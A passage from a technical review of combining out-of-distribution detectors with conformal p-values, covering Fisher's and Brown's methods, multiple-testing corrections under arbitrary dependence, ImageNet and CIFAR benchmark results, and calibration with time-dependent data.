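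Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score in a reference sample and divides by the range, so the scale depends on two extreme examples. If most ID scores lie below 10 but one is 1,000, nearly all scaled scores will be below 0.01. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which is more stable but ignores the shape of the distribution. Suppose one detector's ID scores follow a normal distribution and another's follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. An input at the 99th percentile lies 2.3 standard deviations above the mean for the normal scores and 3.6 for the exponential ones. The exponential detector therefore contributes more to the combined score, although both scores are equally rare.

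This input's percentile is 0.99 on both detectors, and computing percentiles requires only held-out ID images. However, percentiles don't show how far a score exceeds the highest reference score.

Summing detectors' scores can fail to detect OOD inputs even when the scores are on the same scale. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives the example of two independent scores that are standard normal for ID inputs. For OOD inputs, the mean of one rises by 1 and the mean of the other falls by 1. The two shifts cancel in the sum, so it has the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs and can't distinguish them.

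### Fisher's sum over detectors

For a new image $x$, Dadalto and colleagues convert the score from each detector $j$ into a tail share $p_j(x)$, without the "+1" correction of a conformal p-value. They then apply Fisher's test to these shares. The sum $S(x) = -2\sum_j \ln p_j(x)$ now runs over the $k$ detectors for one image instead of over the inputs in a batch.

If the fourteen p-values were independent and uniform, $S$ would follow a chi-squared distribution with 28 degrees of freedom and exceed 41.3 for 5% of ID images. An image with a p-value of 0.001 on one detector and 0.5 on the other thirteen has $S = 31.8$, so a test with that threshold does not flag it. The test does flag an image with a p-value of 0.2 on all fourteen, which has $S = 45.1$. Fourteen mild anomalies are much weaker evidence when the detectors all measure nearly the same thing than when they are independent.

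### Brown's correction for dependent detectors

The problem appears even with two detectors. For independent p-values, the 5% threshold for Fisher's sum is 9.49. If both detectors always give the same percentile $p$, the sum is $-4\ln p$, which exceeds the threshold when $p$ is below $e^{-9.49/4}$. This happens for about 9.3% of ID inputs, almost twice the intended 5%. With fourteen identical detectors, the rate would be about 23%.

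Dadalto and colleagues correct for this with a method that Morton Brown published in 1975. It replaces the usual chi-squared distribution with a rescaled one, $c\,\chi^2_\nu$, which has mean $c\nu$ and variance $2c^2\nu$. Setting these equal to the mean and variance of $S$ on ID data gives the two constants:

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{2\,\mathbb{E}[S]}, \qquad \nu = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[S]^2}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}.$$

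For two identical detectors, the mean is 4 and the variance is 16, so $c = 2$ and $\nu = 2$. The threshold rises to 11.98, which restores the 5% rate exactly.

More generally, if the p-values are uniform and the average correlation between their logarithms is $\rho$, then $c = 1 + (k-1)\rho$ and $\nu = 2k/c$. For fourteen detectors with an average correlation of 0.5, $c$ is 7.5, $\nu$ is about 3.7, and the 5% threshold is roughly 68 instead of 41.3.

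The correction changes the threshold but not the ranking, because every image keeps its original Fisher sum. The AUROC therefore stays the same.

The inequality in the paper's decision rule, equation (11), is reversed. The rule converts the sum to a percentile of the fitted distribution and reports a shift when this percentile is at most $\alpha$, the share of ID images the detector should accept. But a large sum is evidence of a shift, so the rule should flag percentiles above $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the printed version would flag about 95% of ID images and accept the most anomalous ones. The paper's high AUROC values indicate that the experiments used the correct direction.

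### Where the fitted threshold can fail

A rescaled chi-squared distribution can match the mean and variance of the Fisher sum without matching its tail. Suppose the second of two detectors copies the first detector's p-value half the time and gives an independent one otherwise. The sum has mean 4 and variance 12, so Brown's constants are $c = 1.5$ and $\nu = 2.67$. The actual false alarm rate is 4.7% at the fitted 5% threshold, about 1.1% at the 1% threshold and 0.16% at the 0.1% threshold. The correction works well at 5%, but at 0.1% it allows about 60% more false alarms than intended.

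Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence*, found the same weakness in simulations with correlated normal data, where Brown's method tended to give too many false alarms at levels below 5%, even with the exact variance. Their results improved when they also used the skewness and kurtosis of the sum, which describe its asymmetry and the weight of its tails. They were motivated by genetics, where a study of 20,000 genes may need a threshold of 0.00025%. Few OOD detectors need a threshold that small, but one that processes millions of images may well need 0.1%.

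Omitting the "+1" also causes false alarms that raising the threshold can't prevent. If an image scores higher than every held-out image on any one detector, its p-value for that detector is zero and its Fisher sum is infinite. With 1,000 held-out images, this happens to 0.1% of ID images for each detector, and so to as many as 1.4% for fourteen detectors. With the "+1", the smallest possible p-value would be 1/1,001, which would add only 13.8 to the sum.

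Dadalto and colleagues do not prove a finite-sample limit on false alarms, and acknowledge that errors in the estimated percentiles can affect the result. A simple way to obtain a limit is to treat the Fisher sum as an ordinary detection score and compute its conformal p-value using a separate set of ID images. The usual guarantee then holds however strongly the detectors depend on each other. Reehorst and Schniter calibrate their own combined score this way and lower the threshold to guard against an unlucky calibration set. Some combination rules have proven bounds on false alarms without this second calibration, even when the dependence between detectors is unknown.

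### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment used a ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, trained on ImageNet. Dadalto and colleagues mixed ImageNet's 50,000 test images with eight OOD datasets. Earlier researchers had removed images of ImageNet classes from these datasets. Three of the datasets (SSB-Hard, NINCO and Species) closely resemble ImageNet, and the other five are easier to tell apart from it.

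Fisher's sum reached an average AUROC of 89.8%, compared with 88.4% for the best single detector, MaxCos, which uses cosine similarity. In percent, the results by dataset were:

| OOD dataset | Fisher's sum | MaxCos | Best single detector on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 75.8 | 69.6 | 78.2 |
| NINCO | 84.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Species | 88.7 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| SSB-Easy | 91.0 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
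| OpenImage-O | 93.0 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Places | 93.1 | 89.7 | 95.8 |
| iNaturalist | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| Textures | 96.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The combination beat every individual detector on four datasets and lost to at least one on the other four. Most of its average lead over MaxCos comes from SSB-Hard and Places. It was never far behind the best detector, while each individual detector did much worse than the best on at least one dataset.

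Percentiles themselves contributed little to this result. Dadalto and colleagues also tried simpler scalings and combination rules, with these average AUROCs in percent:

| Scaling | Mean of the scores | Most anomalous score | Least anomalous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 89.1 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| Standardisation | 89.3 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Percentile | 89.3 | 88.5 | 86.5 |

Averaging either standardised scores or percentiles gives 89.3%. Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the p-values, adds half a point. Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value to the matching point of a normal distribution before adding, gives 89.6%. Someone who only wants a good ranking could therefore use standardised scores. Percentiles make the result easier to interpret, because each detector's number then has a known meaning.

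On ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, Fisher's sum reached 96.1% and the Mahalanobis distance 96.8%. On the ResNet-50, however, the Mahalanobis distance came last, with 69.6%. A developer who chose it from the transformer results and used it on the ResNet would have scored 20 points lower than with Fisher's sum. Using Fisher's sum on the transformer lowers the score by only 0.7 points.

### Choosing which detectors to combine

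Dadalto and colleagues also tested every subset of the fourteen detectors on the ResNet-50. Larger subsets had better average and worst-case results. The best subset of four reached 91.4%, 1.6 points more than all fourteen together. It contained MaxCos, ReAct (which clips unusually high activations), RMD (a variant of the Mahalanobis distance) and GradN (which uses gradients). On its own, GradN had the second-lowest AUROC of the fourteen, so a weak detector can still add information the others lack.

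The best four detectors for SSB-Hard and the best four for SSB-Easy had none in common. Using only the best four raised the AUROC from 75.8% to 79.7% on SSB-Hard and from 91.0% to 92.0% on SSB-Easy. Finding them requires labelled OOD images, and choosing the best of many subsets on the test data overstates how well it would do on new data. Without OOD images, it is safer to keep all fourteen.

### Windows of images

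To test a group of images, Dadalto and colleagues compute the Fisher sum of each image and compare these sums with those of 1,000 clean reference images. They measure the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two empirical distribution functions.

With windows of three images, all from OpenImage-O, the combination reached an AUROC of 95.7% and MaxCos reached 95.5%, a difference smaller than the variation of about 0.4 points between runs. The gain was clearer on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes. There the combination reached 94.3% and the best single detectors reached 92.2%. With eight images per window, the combination separated fully OOD windows from clean ones perfectly. Windows that mix ID and OOD images are harder to detect.

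Another experiment used a stream of ImageNet images that were gradually corrupted with noise, blur and similar effects, and averaged the detection scores over a sliding window of 64 images. The correlation between the average Fisher sum and the classifier's accuracy was 0.96 in absolute value, averaged over 19 types of corruption. The maximum softmax probability alone did equally well, so combining detectors brought no gain here.

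Window tests can avoid Brown's approximation by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If the reference images and the window are exchangeable and the percentiles come from separate data, this statistic has a known distribution for ID windows, however the detectors depend on each other. The resulting guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over draws of the reference images and the window.

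### An earlier test that combines layers

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, had already combined percentiles within a single network. Each layer of a convolutional network contains many channels, which respond to different visual patterns. Their method, MaSF, works in five steps:

1. It takes the maximum response of each channel and converts it to a p-value by comparison with training images of one class. Both unusually high and unusually low responses count as anomalous.
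2. It combines the channels of each layer with Simes's method, which responds strongly to a few very small p-values.
3. It converts each layer's result to a p-value again, so that layers with more channels do not dominate.
4. It adds the layers' p-values with Fisher's sum.
5. It compares this sum with those of separate validation images and computes a final p-value, including the "+1".

The last step gives MaSF a guarantee that *Combine and Conquer* lacks. Dependence between layers changes the distribution of the sum in the same way for validation images and new images, so there is no need to model it. The last step also makes it safe to use training images in the earlier steps.

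The classes complicate the guarantee, because the true class of a new image is unknown. If the detector computes a p-value for every class and flags the image only when the largest is at most $\alpha$, the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. If it uses only the predicted class, Haroush and colleagues prove the weaker bound

$$\alpha \cdot P(\text{correct class}) + P(\text{wrong class}).$$

For a classifier with 95% accuracy and $\alpha = 5\%$, this bound is 9.75%. Grouping the validation images by predicted class instead of true class would lower the bound to 5%.

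On a benchmark of small images, MaSF detected 96.4% of OOD images on average at a 5% false alarm rate. The best single-layer version detected 64.7%. Combining channels with Simes's method and layers with Fisher's worked better than the reverse, which detected 90.1%. Haroush and colleagues infer that anomalies affect many layers, but that within a layer either few channels show the anomaly or the channels are strongly correlated.

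For these main results, they estimated all the distributions on training images to match the benchmark's protocol, but the guarantee doesn't hold when training images are used this way. They also ran a version with separate validation images, for which the guarantee does hold, on twelve of the eighteen pairings of network, ID data and OOD data. Both versions detected about 98% of OOD images on those twelve, so keeping the guarantee made almost no difference to detection.

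### Evidence from other benchmarks

Adding more scores does not always help. Reehorst and Schniter combined 24 scores from networks trained on CIFAR-10. Using all 24 instead of four of them raised the average detection rate at 5% false alarms from 82.6% to 86.2%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 54.3% for CIFAR-100 images, the hardest of the four OOD sets. Their combination rule, which gives extra weight to scores that indicate an anomaly, had an average AUROC of 96.8%, almost the same as Fisher's sum at 96.7%.

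Recent results suggest that combinations help most when the type of shift is unfamiliar. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines a score based on the classifier's raw outputs with one that measures how close an image is to a decision boundary and another that measures how consistently the classifier responds when the image is transformed. On four ImageNet classifiers, TriScore had a higher mean AUROC than 15 other detectors under adversarial shifts that did not adapt to it. On standard OOD benchmarks, it was only competitive.

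Combining detectors leaves less room for improvement when a single detector is already strong. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation images, some version of the Mahalanobis distance was the best of 21 detectors or within 2.3 points of the best for every classifier. Even so, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%.

The largest reported gains come from using OOD data to choose the combination. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, searched for good combinations among 28 detectors on OpenOOD. They tried four rules for combining detectors, including a majority vote and the share of ID images that score no higher than the test image on every detector at once. The best combinations improved on the best single detector by 0.4 to 4.5 AUROC points, depending on the benchmark. Combining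 more than four detectors brought no further gain.

*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) multiplies several scores instead. With one ImageNet classifier, this missed 27.57% of OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate, a 6% improvement on the best single method. Rakotoarivony also proves that the product widens the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores. A wider gap doesn't establish better detection, since doubling any score also doubles the gap without changing how the images rank.

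Novello and colleagues chose their combinations on half of the OOD images and tested them on the other half, so both halves came from the same datasets. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show how misleading this kind of test can be. They fitted combinations on OOD images and tested them either on new images from the same dataset or on a dataset they had left out entirely. For comparison, they used VarRatio, a score computed from an image's distances to the class centres, with nothing fitted on OOD data. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

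| Combination | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, left-out dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, left-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no fitting | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| Linear, 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network, 13 summary scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear, all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On CIFAR-100, every fitted combination in the table beat VarRatio on the dataset used for fitting but did worse than VarRatio on the left-out one. The combinations had partly learned to recognise a particular dataset. Lee and Kang did not test Novello and colleagues' rules, which are fitted far less to OOD data, but their gains from searching for the best detectors probably also shrink on a new kind of shift.

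This criticism doesn't apply to the combination of all fourteen detectors in *Combine and Conquer*, because Fisher's sum has no parameters fitted to OOD data. But some of the individual detectors, such as ODIN, have constants that their inventors tuned on OOD images. This may matter little, because Lee and Kang found no inflation when they tuned a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset and tested it on other datasets.

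## Guarantees when detectors depend on each other in unknown ways

A simple way to combine detectors is to raise an alarm whenever any of them does. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (Ali, 2026) applies this rule to software that looks for changes that would reverse an unfavourable decision, such as a rejected loan application. To keep out implausible suggestions, Ali requires each one to pass three detectors: an isolation forest, a nearest-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Each detector's threshold is calibrated for a 5% false alarm rate.

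Ali notes that this does not guarantee a joint false alarm rate of 5%. The joint rate is 5% if the three detectors always flag the same ID rows, 14.3% if they are independent, and 15% if they never flag the same row. On real rows from a census dataset, the detectors flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4%, so the joint rate was between 7.1% and 17.9%. Requiring suggestions to pass all three detectors cut the share of cases with a usable suggestion from 59.7% to 54.2% on the census data, and from 92.4% to 31.8% on a credit dataset. Without the joint false alarm rate, nobody can tell how many of the lost suggestions were plausible.

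With fourteen detectors at 5% each, the joint rate can be anywhere from 5% to 70%.

### Why the result for batches does not carry over

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also combines many p-values, and it remains valid when they share a calibration set because the resulting dependence is positive. But Bates and colleagues proved this for p-values of different, independent inputs that share only the calibration scores. When several detectors score the same input, a feature that makes one p-value large may make another small. For example, if one detector flags unusually bright images and another flags unusually dark ones, an ordinary image with a low p-value from one will have a high p-value from the other.

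*Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2023) states that the positive dependence condition fails here because the p-values are highly dependent through the common input. It is more accurate to say that the condition may fail, since two identical detectors are as dependent as possible and their p-values still satisfy it. The difficulty is that the user doesn't know the direction of the dependence.

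Some kinds of dependence can push the procedure's false alarm rate above the chosen level, even with two detectors. At the 5% level, the procedure raises an alarm if the smaller p-value is at most 0.025 or if both are at most 0.05. Suppose that whenever one p-value is below 0.025, the other is above 0.05, and that whenever one lies between 0.025 and 0.05, so does the other. Each p-value can still be uniform. The procedure then flags 2.5% of ID inputs because of the first p-value alone, 2.5% because of the second alone and 2.5% because of both, for a total of 7.5%.

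This is 1 + 1/2 times the intended rate. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) confirms that, for K detectors, the factor that covers every possible dependence is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

### A test that allows any dependence

The test of Magesh and colleagues has one hypothesis for each of the K scores, namely that the score comes from its ID distribution. For an ID input, all K hypotheses are true. The test computes a conformal p-value for each score from the same n calibration examples and sorts the p-values, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest. It then finds

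$$m = \max\left\{ i : p_{(i)} \le \frac{\alpha\, i}{C(K)\,K} \right\}, \qquad C(K) = (1+\varepsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{j},$$

and raises an alarm if at least one p-value meets its threshold, which means that the test rejects at least one hypothesis. The harmonic sum in C(K) covers the dependence between detectors. The factor 1 + ε, where the user picks ε > 0, covers the risk of an unlucky calibration set.

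The harmonic sum, H, comes from an accounting argument, which assumes for now that the p-values are exactly uniform and ε = 0. We split each false alarm equally among the rejected hypotheses, so each gets a share of 1/ℓ when there are ℓ rejections. A hypothesis whose p-value lies between the (j − 1)-th and j-th thresholds is rejected only if there are at least j rejections, so its share is at most 1/j. The p-value falls in that interval with probability α/(KH). Summing over all intervals gives an expected share of at most α/K per detector, and so at most α in total. The argument doesn't use the joint distribution of the p-values.

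Conformal p-values are not exactly uniform for a given calibration set, so the theorem also needs a condition on n. Write $\alpha_j = \alpha j/(C(K)K)$ for the thresholds and $a_j = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha_j \rfloor$. For a given calibration set, the false alarm rate of one detector at threshold $\alpha_j$ follows the Beta distribution from the SVHN experiment, with parameters $a_j$ and $n+1-a_j$. Let $B_j$ be a random number with this distribution. The condition is

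$$P\Big(B_j \le (1+\varepsilon)\frac{a_j}{n+1}\Big) \ge 1 - \frac{\delta}{K^2} \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, K.$$

If it holds, then for a new ID input

$$P\Big(P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{calibration set}) \le \alpha\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Dividing by K² accounts for every pair of a detector and a threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K² false alarm rates are at most 1 + ε times their thresholds, and C(K) already includes the factor 1 + ε.

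### What the correction costs

With fourteen detectors, the harmonic sum is about 3.25. At a level of 5%, and ignoring ε, a single detector can trigger an alarm on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.05/(14 × 3.25), or about 0.0011. A conformal p-value that small requires at least 910 calibration examples.

The guarantee for a particular calibration set requires many more calibration examples. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, it needs about 31,000 for fourteen detectors and about 5,000 for five. A larger ε reduces this number but also lowers the thresholds. With ε = 6.6, about 6,900 examples are enough for fourteen detectors, but a single detector can then trigger an alarm only if the input scores higher than every calibration example.

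The simpler Bonferroni rule raises an alarm if any p-value is at most α/K, which is 0.0036 for fourteen detectors. Its false alarm rate cannot exceed α, because the K individual rates add up to at most α. Bonferroni's threshold is more than three times the ordered test's corrected threshold for the smallest p-value, 0.0011. The corrected thresholds exceed Bonferroni's only from the fourth-smallest p-value onwards, so the ordered test can raise an alarm when Bonferroni does not only if at least four detectors give low p-values.

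Other rules that are valid under any dependence average the p-values. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, list twice the arithmetic mean and e (about 2.72) times the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean needs the factor of two. Suppose that whenever one of two p-values is below 2α, the other equals 2α minus that value. Their mean is then exactly α for a share 2α of ID inputs, so flagging every input with a mean of at most α would produce twice the intended rate of false alarms.

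The rules need very different evidence. For fourteen detectors and a 5% level, an alarm requires:

| Rule | p-value of one detector if the other thirteen give 0.5 | p-value if all fourteen agree |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| Ordered p-values with harmonic sum | 0.0011 | 0.0154 |
| e times the geometric mean | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.0184 |
| Twice the arithmetic mean | impossible | 0.025 |

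Averaging suits shifts that affect every detector a little, Bonferroni suits those that only one detector picks up, and the ordered rule is a compromise between them. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) improves on the ordered rule with a "grid harmonic" rule that has the same guarantee and is never less sensitive, and sometimes more.

### Separate tests and sums

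In the earlier example from Magesh and colleagues, one score's mean rises by 1 and the other's falls by 1, so a test of their sum at the 5% level detects only 5% of OOD inputs.

Separate tests can detect this shift. Because the scores in the example are independent, Magesh and colleagues omit the harmonic factor and use a threshold of 0.025 for the smaller p-value and 0.05 for the larger. This test detects 17% of OOD inputs, almost all of them through the score that rises. If both means rise by 1 instead, the sum detects 41%, compared with 32% for the separate tests. Without knowing that the scores were independent, a user would have to include the harmonic factor, and the separate tests would then detect only 13% in the first case and 25% in the second.

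The separate tests also always detect at least as much as the better score would alone at half the significance level. This is useful protection against cancellation, but it guarantees almost nothing if neither score rises under the shift.

### The 2023 experiments

Magesh and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. They combined the energy score with Mahalanobis distances and Gram matrix scores from each of several layers. A Gram matrix score measures how far the correlations between a layer's channels fall outside the range seen in training, and the energy score is a smoothed version of the largest class output. This gave eleven scores for a ResNet34 and nine for a DenseNet, both convolutional networks. They used 5,000 training images for calibration and computed the class means and ranges from 45,000 others.

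For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, these are the percentages of OOD images detected at a false alarm rate of 10%:

| OOD data | Mahalanobis (one layer) | Gram | Energy | Vote of all scores | Bonferroni | Ordered p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.0 | 90.0 | 42.4 | 83.3 | 91.1 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet | 82.8 | 80.0 | 94.9 | 81.0 | 95.9 | 97.2 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 84.1 | 81.8 | 96.9 | 83.8 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
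| iSUN (scenes) | 83.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 81.7 | 94.8 | 96.3 |

The energy score did very well on three datasets but missed more than half of the SVHN house numbers. The ordered test was the best method in every row of the table. On the ResNet34, it detected between 97.0% and 98.0% of out-of-distribution inputs, while the energy score detected between 73% and 81%. In that network, scores from the fourth layer helped most with SVHN, while Mahalanobis distances from the second, third and fifth layers helped with the other three datasets.

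With SVHN as the ID data, the ordered test on all scores detected more than 99.8% of images from three of the OOD datasets. With the DenseNet, it detected 95.2% of CIFAR-10 images, while combining only the Mahalanobis distances detected 97.6%. The earlier version of the paper, *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also covers networks trained on CIFAR-100. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, combining the Mahalanobis and Gram scores detected 70.8% of SVHN images, while the Gram score alone detected 77.9%.

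All these comparisons fix the actual false alarm rate at 10%. The harmonic factor does not affect the comparisons because it lowers every threshold in the same proportion. The results therefore show that ordered p-values rank images well, but a user who sets the thresholds by the theorem will often have a lower false alarm rate and detect fewer out-of-distribution images.

Magesh and colleagues checked the theorem separately. The false alarm rate stayed within the bound for both networks and both ID datasets, well below it for the DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and close to it for the ResNet34 on SVHN. A bound that allows for the worst possible dependence should normally be somewhat higher than the actual rate, so the close result may partly reflect the use of training images for calibration, which can make ordinary new images look too unusual. With eleven scores and both α and δ at 10%, setting ε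 = 1 requires about 10,600 calibration images. The 5,000 images meet the condition only with a larger ε, such as 3.

### Three layers of a language model

Gupta and colleagues applied the merging rules to two language models specialised in medicine, one for eye care and one for mental health. To score a question, they switch off the most active neurons in a layer, a few at a time, until another language model judges that the answer's meaning has changed. A question is treated as more anomalous if this takes fewer neurons. They compute a conformal p-value for each of three layers and merge them.

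On questions about COVID-19 and general medicine, the merged p-value had a higher AUROC than all the baselines, which included using a single layer and taking a majority vote. The eye-care model's false alarm rate always stayed below the chosen threshold. The mental health model's rate exceeded some of the higher thresholds, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to unrepresentative calibration data.

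One of their four rules lacks the guarantee they claim for it. They multiply the harmonic mean of the p-values by ln K, which is correct only in the limit as K, the number of p-values, grows large. For three layers the factor must be about 2.7, but ln 3 is 1.1, so the worst kind of dependence could produce 2.5 times the intended number of false alarms.

The majority vote also has a guarantee, though a weaker one, even though they describe it as having none. If each of three detectors flags at most 5% of ID inputs, an ID input receives at most 0.15 flags on average. A majority needs at least two flags, so the vote flags at most 7.5% of ID inputs. For any number of detectors, the rate is at most twice the individual level, which matches the result for majority votes over prediction sets in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

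### Calibrating after combining

All these corrections guard against the worst possible dependence. A user with a fresh sample of ID inputs can avoid them by treating the combined number as a new detection score, as Reehorst and Schniter do.

Suppose the detectors, the data used to compute their percentiles and the combining rule are fixed. Together they define a function M that gives each input a score, where a higher score means a more anomalous input. The final p-value of a new input is the usual conformal p-value, computed by comparing its score with those of n fresh ID inputs.

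If the new input is also ID, the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, and applying the same function to each keeps the resulting numbers exchangeable. The rank argument for a single score therefore applies. Dependence between the detectors changes the distribution of M in the same way for the fresh inputs and the new one.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses the same step to recalibrate a majority vote, without assuming that the individual sets were already valid. Similarly, a detector with wrongly computed p-values can make M less sensitive but can't invalidate the final p-value. Brown's correction instead takes its threshold from a fitted distribution.

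With a final threshold of 0.05, only 19 fresh examples are needed before anything can be flagged, compared with 910 for the harmonic correction with fourteen detectors. The single-threshold correction is enough to protect against an unlucky calibration set, however many detectors there are. The user can keep the ordered rule of Magesh and colleagues by using the smallest value of $p_{(i)}/i$, with its sign reversed, as the combined number. This preserves the rule's good ranking of the images and makes the harmonic factor unnecessary.

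*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) describes two options for averaged p-values, which are to accept the factor of two or to rank the combined values by their empirical distribution.

### How iDECODe aggregates its scores

In iDECODe, the dependent scores come from one model. Kaur and colleagues trained a network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images to recognise how an image had been scaled, rotated and distorted. The detector applies five random transformations to a new image and adds up the network's errors, which are dependent because they concern the same image. It then compares this sum with the sums for held-out calibration images, each with five transformations of its own. Because iDECODe compares sums instead of converting each error to a p-value, it needs no correction for the dependence.

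Using several transformations improved detection considerably. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the detection rates in percent were:

| OOD data | One transformation | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84.1 | 93.8 | 97.1 |
| LSUN | 55.7 | 64.2 | 67.5 |
| ImageNet | 60.7 | 70.3 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.8 | 48.7 | 51.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 88.6 | 99.97 | 100.0 |

To check the false alarm rate, Kaur and colleagues drew calibration sets of 1,000 images from 5,000 held-out images five times. On average, the rate did not exceed the threshold, for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5.

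The calibration images must go through the same aggregation as the new image. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) describes the mistake of comparing an average of several scores with individual calibration scores. If the scores are independent and normal, an average of five exceeds the 5% threshold for single scores only about once in 8,500 ID inputs, so the detector would miss many real shifts. When the scores come from separate observations, averaging the calibration scores in groups of five restores the guarantee but leaves a fifth as many calibration values. iDECODe avoids this loss because it can transform every calibration image five times.

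### Why the calibration data must be fresh

A user with little data may want to use the same calibration set twice, first to compute each detector's p-values and then to rank the number that combines them. This can break the guarantee, because each calibration example belongs to the set used to compute its p-values, while a new input does not.

Suppose there are 999 calibration examples and fourteen detectors, and the combined number is the smallest of an input's fourteen p-values. A new input that scores higher than all calibration examples on some detector gets a p-value of 1/1,000 there. A calibration example's p-value is always at least 2/1,000, because the count of scores at least as high as its own includes its own score. The new input's smallest p-value is therefore lower than that of every calibration example, and its final p-value is 0.001. An ID input has a 1/1,000 chance of scoring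 highest on any one detector. If the same input never scores highest on two detectors, its chance of scoring highest on at least one is 1.4%, fourteen times the intended rate of 0.1%.

The error matters less at higher thresholds. If no input is extreme on two detectors at once, the same calculation for a threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm rate of 5.6%.

Reusing the data is safe if the new input is also included in the first comparison. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) states that the standard guarantee holds when the data are exchangeable and the score function treats them symmetrically. A user can meet the second condition by ranking all 1,000 inputs, including the new one, against one another on each detector before combining the ranks. The calibration examples' combined values must then be recomputed for every new input, so a separate calibration set is usually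 easier.

Choosing weights for the detectors also requires data separate from the calibration set. *Weighted Aggregation of Conformity Scores for Classification* (2024) selects its weights on the first parts of the data and calibrates on another. If the user instead picks the weights that give the lowest threshold on the calibration set itself, ordinary new inputs will tend to exceed that threshold too often.

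The worst-case rules are still useful when nobody can run all the detectors on the same fresh inputs. For instance, a hospital might receive p-values for a scan from several suppliers, each with its own private calibration data. If every supplier's p-value is valid for the hospital's ordinary scans, the Bonferroni rule limits the joint false alarm rate without further data.

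## Calibration data collected over time or in groups

A fresh sample of ID inputs gives a valid p-value only if its scores are exchangeable with the new input's score, meaning that reordering the scores does not change their joint distribution. Many practical calibration sets fail this condition. A car's camera records many frames per second, each almost identical to the one before, and shuffling them would produce a jumpy sequence unlike real video. A sensor reading drifts slowly through the day. A hospital may have 1,000 scans from only 50 patients, and shuffling scans between patients would destroy the resemblance between scans of the same person.

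Calibrating on consecutive video frames can produce far more false alarms than intended. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the score stays constant for 20 frames, then jumps to a new independent value. A calibration set of 1,000 consecutive frames then contains only about 50 different scores, so an ID frame recorded much later has about a 1.9% chance of scoring higher than all of them. Such a frame gets a p-value of 1/1,001, so at a threshold of 0.001 the detector raises almost twenty times the intended number of false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, the false alarm rate is about 6%, much closer to the intended 5%.

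Most theory on this problem concerns prediction intervals for forecasts, but it also applies directly to detectors. A conformal interval contains the true value when the score is at or below a threshold, and a detector flags an input when its score is above the same threshold. The detector's false alarm rate is therefore one minus the interval's coverage. For example, if a forecast interval covers 93% instead of 95%, the corresponding detector has 7% false alarms instead of 5%.

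### A bound when dependence fades

Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why ordinary conformal intervals often work well on time series even though neighbouring observations are far from exchangeable. Their explanation uses the switch coefficient, which measures how much the distribution of a series changes when its beginning and end swap places.

Take the n calibration scores and the new score $S_{n+1}$ in order of time, and build two shorter series from them. For one, delete τ consecutive scores so that exactly k scores remain after the gap. For the other, delete the τ scores that follow the first k, then move those first k scores to the end. Both series have n + 1 − τ scores, but one ends with $S_{n+1}$ and the other with $S_k$. The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities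 that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\Psi_{k,\tau} = d_{TV}\Big((S_1,\dots,S_{n+1-\tau-k},\,S_{n+2-k},\dots,S_{n+1}),\ (S_{k+\tau+1},\dots,S_{n+1},\,S_1,\dots,S_k)\Big).$$

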